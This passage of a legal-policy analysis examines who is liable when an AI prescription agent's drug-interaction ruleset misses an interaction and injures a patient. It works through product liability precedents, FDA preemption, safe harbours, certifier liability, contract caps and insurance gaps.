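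*Brocklesby v. United States* goes further, holding a publisher liable for an error in a government procedure. A World Airways cargo plane crashed in Alaska in 1973, killing its crew of six. Jeppesen had published a faulty approach procedure that it took from the FAA. *Spatial Products* (2008) explains that the jury considered breach of warranty, negligence and strict liability, which does not require fault. Jeppesen argued that it had merely republished a government rule, but the appeals court upheld the verdict in a 1985 opinion by Judge Beezer. Jeppesen had turned the text into a graphic product, could have detected the error, and had a way to ask the FAA to correct it.

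Applied to R3, *Brocklesby* means that copying an official drug label may not protect the supplier if the label is wrong. This is harsh, because a publisher cannot change an official procedure by itself. But it makes a company responsible for checking when it sells its work as complete and can spot errors its customers will not look for. The error in the example came from a private data company, so the supplier's position is weaker than Jeppesen's.

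Later courts have limited the principle. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. The same appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aviation charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to produce its intended result.

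The hardest precedent for Dennis is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey used a scoring formula to help judges decide whom to release before trial, and a man released under the system allegedly killed someone three days later. A federal appeals court held that the formula was not a product under New Jersey's statute, because its developer did not distribute it commercially and it was neither tangible property nor anything similar. The court regarded the formula's output as information and guidance, and a supplier could make the same argument about a ruleset. But the formula was free and its output was advice to a judge, whereas the clinic pays for R3, which determines whether a prescription goes out.

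In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling supports Dennis, whose complaint is about how the gate works rather than an opinion it expressed, but an early ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

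If a ruleset counts as a product, American law usually treats its supplier like the supplier of any other component, who is liable when the component itself is defective. The drug missing from R3 would be such a defect. If R3 had been correct but the agent had sent it an incomplete medicine list, the supplier would generally be liable only if it had played a substantial part in designing the connection between R3 and the agent.

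### How FDA's route of approval changes the claim

Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from FDA's or add to them. A verdict that a device should have been safer can count as such a requirement, so FDA's approval can block a lawsuit. This effect, called preemption, depends on the kind of review the device went through.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a pacemaker failed and its user needed emergency surgery. The Supreme Court let the claims proceed because the device's 510(k) clearance had not imposed safety requirements specific to the pacemaker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The Court held that FDA's premarket approval of the catheter barred the claims. It noted that FDA spent roughly 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application, compared with 20 hours for a 510(k).

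If the clinic's agent had 510(k) clearance, like the insulin app UpDoc, Dennis could therefore sue its maker. If it had premarket approval, he probably could not argue that R3 needed a better list than the one FDA had approved. But he could argue that the maker had broken FDA's own requirements, for example by releasing version 2.1 without the tests in its authorised change control plan. The law is less settled for devices that enter by the De Novo route, where FDA does set requirements for the new type of device. It is also unclear whether preemption would cover a rule that a maker added under a change control plan, since FDA would have reviewed the plan but not the rule.

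The case for preemption, as the majority in *Riegel* argued, is that FDA considers everyone a device affects, while a jury sees only the person it injured. This argument applies strongly to a gate, because a jury would hear from Dennis but not from the patients who would run out of tablets if R3 blocked too much. After enough verdicts for plaintiffs like him, suppliers might block every doubtful case.

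In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that Congress had passed the device law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to compensation. The FDA can also miss a danger that appears only in use, and lawsuits bring out internal documents that regulators never see. If a ruleset changes every month, a two-year-old approval is a poor reason to block a claim about the current version.

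Aviation law takes the opposite approach. Advocate Magazine's *Minimum equipment list* explains that the FAA's rules are minimum standards, that manufacturers bear ultimate responsibility for safety, and that Congress expressly preserved other legal remedies. An aircraft maker can therefore hold a valid FAA certificate and still lose a lawsuit over its design.

### Should a certificate protect a company from lawsuits?

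A safe harbour is a law that protects a company from some claims if it meets stated conditions. California's failed bill SB 813 would have created one for certified developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect AI developers when a professional such as a doctor uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly.

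The RISE Act probably would not apply to Dennis's renewal, because no professional made the decision. But if the gate had escalated his case and a clinician had approved it, the act could shift most of the cost to that clinician, who may never have seen the rules.

The form of protection makes a great difference.

| Protection for a certified supplier | Effect on Dennis's $1.2 million claim |
|---|---|
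| Presumption that the supplier took reasonable care | He can still win by showing that it skipped the tests |
| Cap of $250,000 | He must seek the other $950,000 from the developer, the clinic or the certifier |
| Full immunity | He must seek the whole amount from the others |

Protection from liability gives companies a reason to submit to a voluntary scheme. It can also keep small suppliers in a market where one verdict could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 after companies stopped selling materials for medical implants for fear of lawsuits. The act shields suppliers of implant materials and parts, but not if what they supply fails to meet the contract's specifications. A similar law for rulesets would not protect the supplier of version 2.1 if the contract required R3 to block every interaction on the official label.

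Kierans and colleagues want the US government to certify the most advanced AI developers and limit their liability in exchange. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents at the amount of insurance available to the industry. They point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage from an accident. The insurance would matter more to Dennis than the cap, because a safe harbour without a guaranteed source of compensation would only move the loss onto him.

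The main objection is that a company with less to lose will take less care. Suppose that careful testing costs a supplier $20,000 per release and prevents an average of $60,000 in injuries. A supplier that pays for all the injuries would do the testing. If a cap left it paying only a quarter of the injury costs, testing would save it just $15,000, so it would be cheaper to skip the tests. A certifier that checked every release could compensate for the missing tests, but the certifier in the example did not check every release.

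Lawsuits are an unreliable incentive too. If only one injured patient in five recognised the cause and won, the same testing would save the supplier $12,000 even without a cap. That rate may well be realistic because missed blocks are hard to notice. Neither lawsuits nor certificates are likely to be enough alone. Lawsuits also punish missed blocks much more than false blocks, which pushes suppliers to block too much. A safe harbour that required suppliers to limit both kinds of error could reduce that pressure.

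NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) records disagreement among people who responded to the US government agency's request for public comments on AI accountability. Few respondents discussed safe harbours from liability. Some doubted that AI companies should be protected when their systems cause harm, while others wanted protection for researchers, and perhaps auditors, who test AI systems in good faith. The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned of "liability-washing", where a company commissions an audit mainly to avoid responsibility. An example would be a ruleset's owner using a certificate for version 2.0 to defend version 2.1.

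### When the certifier is to blame

#### Private certifiers in the United States

American courts often start from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by judges and scholars. It covers anyone who provides a client with a service that is necessary to protect someone else. A provider who does the work carelessly is liable for the resulting physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victim, or if the client or the victim relied on the work.

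A federal court applied this principle to the testing laboratory UL in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967). A fire extinguisher built to a UL-approved design exploded and injured a man. The court refused to dismiss the claim against UL, because a laboratory that undertakes to test for safety can owe a duty to the people who use the product. The court did not decide whether UL had been careless.

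The certifier in Dennis's case had promised to rerun the tests and did not. If the supplier skipped its own tests because it expected the certifier to run them, that would be reliance by the certifier's client. It is less clear whether the clinic's reliance on the certificate would count, since the clinic is neither the certifier's client nor the injured person. The certifier could also argue that it left Dennis no worse off, because version 2.1 would have been just as dangerous without a certificate. Dennis could answer that the clinic would not have installed it without one.

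A certifier can be liable for its standard as well as its tests. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association set standards for blood banks but had not recommended a test that could have screened out some infected donors. New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that found the association 30% responsible. Other courts have been less willing to hold bodies liable when they only write standards. Still, a certifier whose checklist omits a well-known risk factor such as pregnancy could face a similar claim.

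The Future Society told NTIA that auditors should not bear all the liability because they cannot find every new risk. It preferred that developers, deployers and auditors share it. Sharing seems right for version 2.1, since any of the three could have caught the omission with a single test. A certifier with no liability has little reason to run that test, but one liable for every failure would probably charge more than most suppliers could afford, or certify nothing new.

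#### Government inspectors

If a federal agency had approved version 2.1, Dennis would probably get nothing from it. In 1973, a lavatory fire filled the cabin of a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 with smoke, and 124 people died. Families and the airline argued that the government had carelessly certified the aircraft. Burger (1984) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Varig Airlines* that the government was immune because the law protects decisions that involve policy judgement. The FAA had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work rather than inspect every part, and the Court would not overrule the agency's choice about how to use its staff.

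In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court held that the immunity did not bar a claim over a polio vaccine, because the family alleged that officials had broken specific, mandatory rules. An official who skipped a required rerun of 500 test cases would therefore be more exposed to liability than one who could choose which cases to run. State immunity law covers state agencies such as Utah's, and it often protects licensing and inspection too.

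Immunity lets an agency approve useful products without risking a lawsuit over each one. But if certification moves from a private body to a public one, that immunity can remove a source of compensation for people harmed when a ruleset fails.

#### The PIP breast implants

The longest-running test of a certifier's liability in Europe concerns TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker. PIP went bankrupt in 2010 after its use of industrial silicone came to light, so thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

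A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to test devices, examine business records or visit unannounced. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all necessary steps. The Court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court.

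In 2013, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021, and the highest court largely upheld the findings of fault in 2023. Much of the argument was about whether auditors should have checked how much approved gel PIP was buying. Women who sued early waited about ten years, and the amount each could claim still depended on individual proof.

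The Court of Justice's test would make a certifier responsible for acting on warning signs. If the new interaction list was supposed to be longer than the old one but was missing a drug from it, a simple comparison would reveal the problem. The certifier could hardly claim, as TÜV Rheinland could about PIP, that the supplier had deceived it. But the certifier did not write the list, so a German or French court might hold it liable for only part of the loss.

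### Contracts

A software supplier's contract usually caps what it owes its customer, often at a year's fees. An indemnity is one company's promise to cover another's losses from certain claims. Neither prevents Dennis from suing, because he didn't sign either contract. The EU directive also forbids companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person.

Suppose the clinic pays the supplier $30,000 a year, which is also the cap, and a court divides the blame among the defendants. In a state that lets Dennis collect everything from one defendant, he might choose the clinic because it has insurance. The clinic would then try to recover the others' shares.

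| Party | Share of blame | Share of $1.2 million | Amount the clinic recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 50% | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| Developer | 20% | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Certifier | 10% | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Clinic | 20% | $240,000 | – |

If the cap applies to this kind of recovery, the clinic pays $810,000, more than three times its share, while the supplier pays 5% of its share. In Utah and many other states, each defendant pays only its share. The clinic would owe $240,000 there, but if the supplier went bankrupt, Dennis would lose up to $600,000.

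EU law lets a product manufacturer agree in advance not to recover compensation it pays from a software supplier with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. This could help a new ruleset supplier win customers, though the agent's developer would then need to test the rules more carefully. The supplier would remain liable to the injured person.

A clinic with enough bargaining power can ask for a separate, higher liability cap for patient injuries, equal to the supplier's insurance coverage. Reed Smith also advises companies to agree on who is responsible for safety updates and to secure access to the information they would need in court. The clinic would need the old versions of the rules, the test results and the gate's logs, kept for at least the ten years in which an EU patient can normally sue.

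### Insurance

The clinic has malpractice insurance, the developer may have product liability insurance, and the supplier may have a technology policy that pays when its software costs a customer money. Technology policies often exclude bodily injury, so the supplier, the party most to blame, could have no cover for Dennis's claim.

General liability policies may not fill the gap. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. R3 is a fixed list, but the agent that used it runs on a language model. An insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI, while the supplier would reply that it came from a line missing from the list. The supplier should settle the policy wording before it sells anything.

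Some insurers now offer policies for AI. One sold through Lloyd's of London since 2025 pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did at the start. It could cover harm caused by an updated model that stopped recognising symptoms, but it might not cover harm caused by a wrong rule if the model still worked as before. Companies can also get cover through AIUC-1 certification, as ElevenLabs did, but an insurer can learn little about missing drug interactions from its simulated attacks.

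Doctronic's malpractice policy, which covers the AI, is closer to what the clinic needs. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's claim that the policy ensures the system is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. The policy can pay for a mistake, but only courts and legislatures can decide what legal standard applies. The article does not give the policy's limit or exclusions. Because Doctronic writes its own rules, its policy also avoids a dispute the clinic would face, in which four companies' insurers each blame the other three.

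The largest problem for insurers is that one release can injure many people. If version 2.1 harmed 40 patients like Dennis at different clinics, their losses would reach $48 million. A policy with a $10 million limit could cover about 21% of that. Insurers often treat all claims from one defect as a single event, so renewing the policy the next year would not provide another $10 million for those claims. Many policies also cover only claims made while they are in force. If the supplier closed before Dennis sued, there might be no policy to pay him unless the supplier's contracts had required it to buy cover for later claims.
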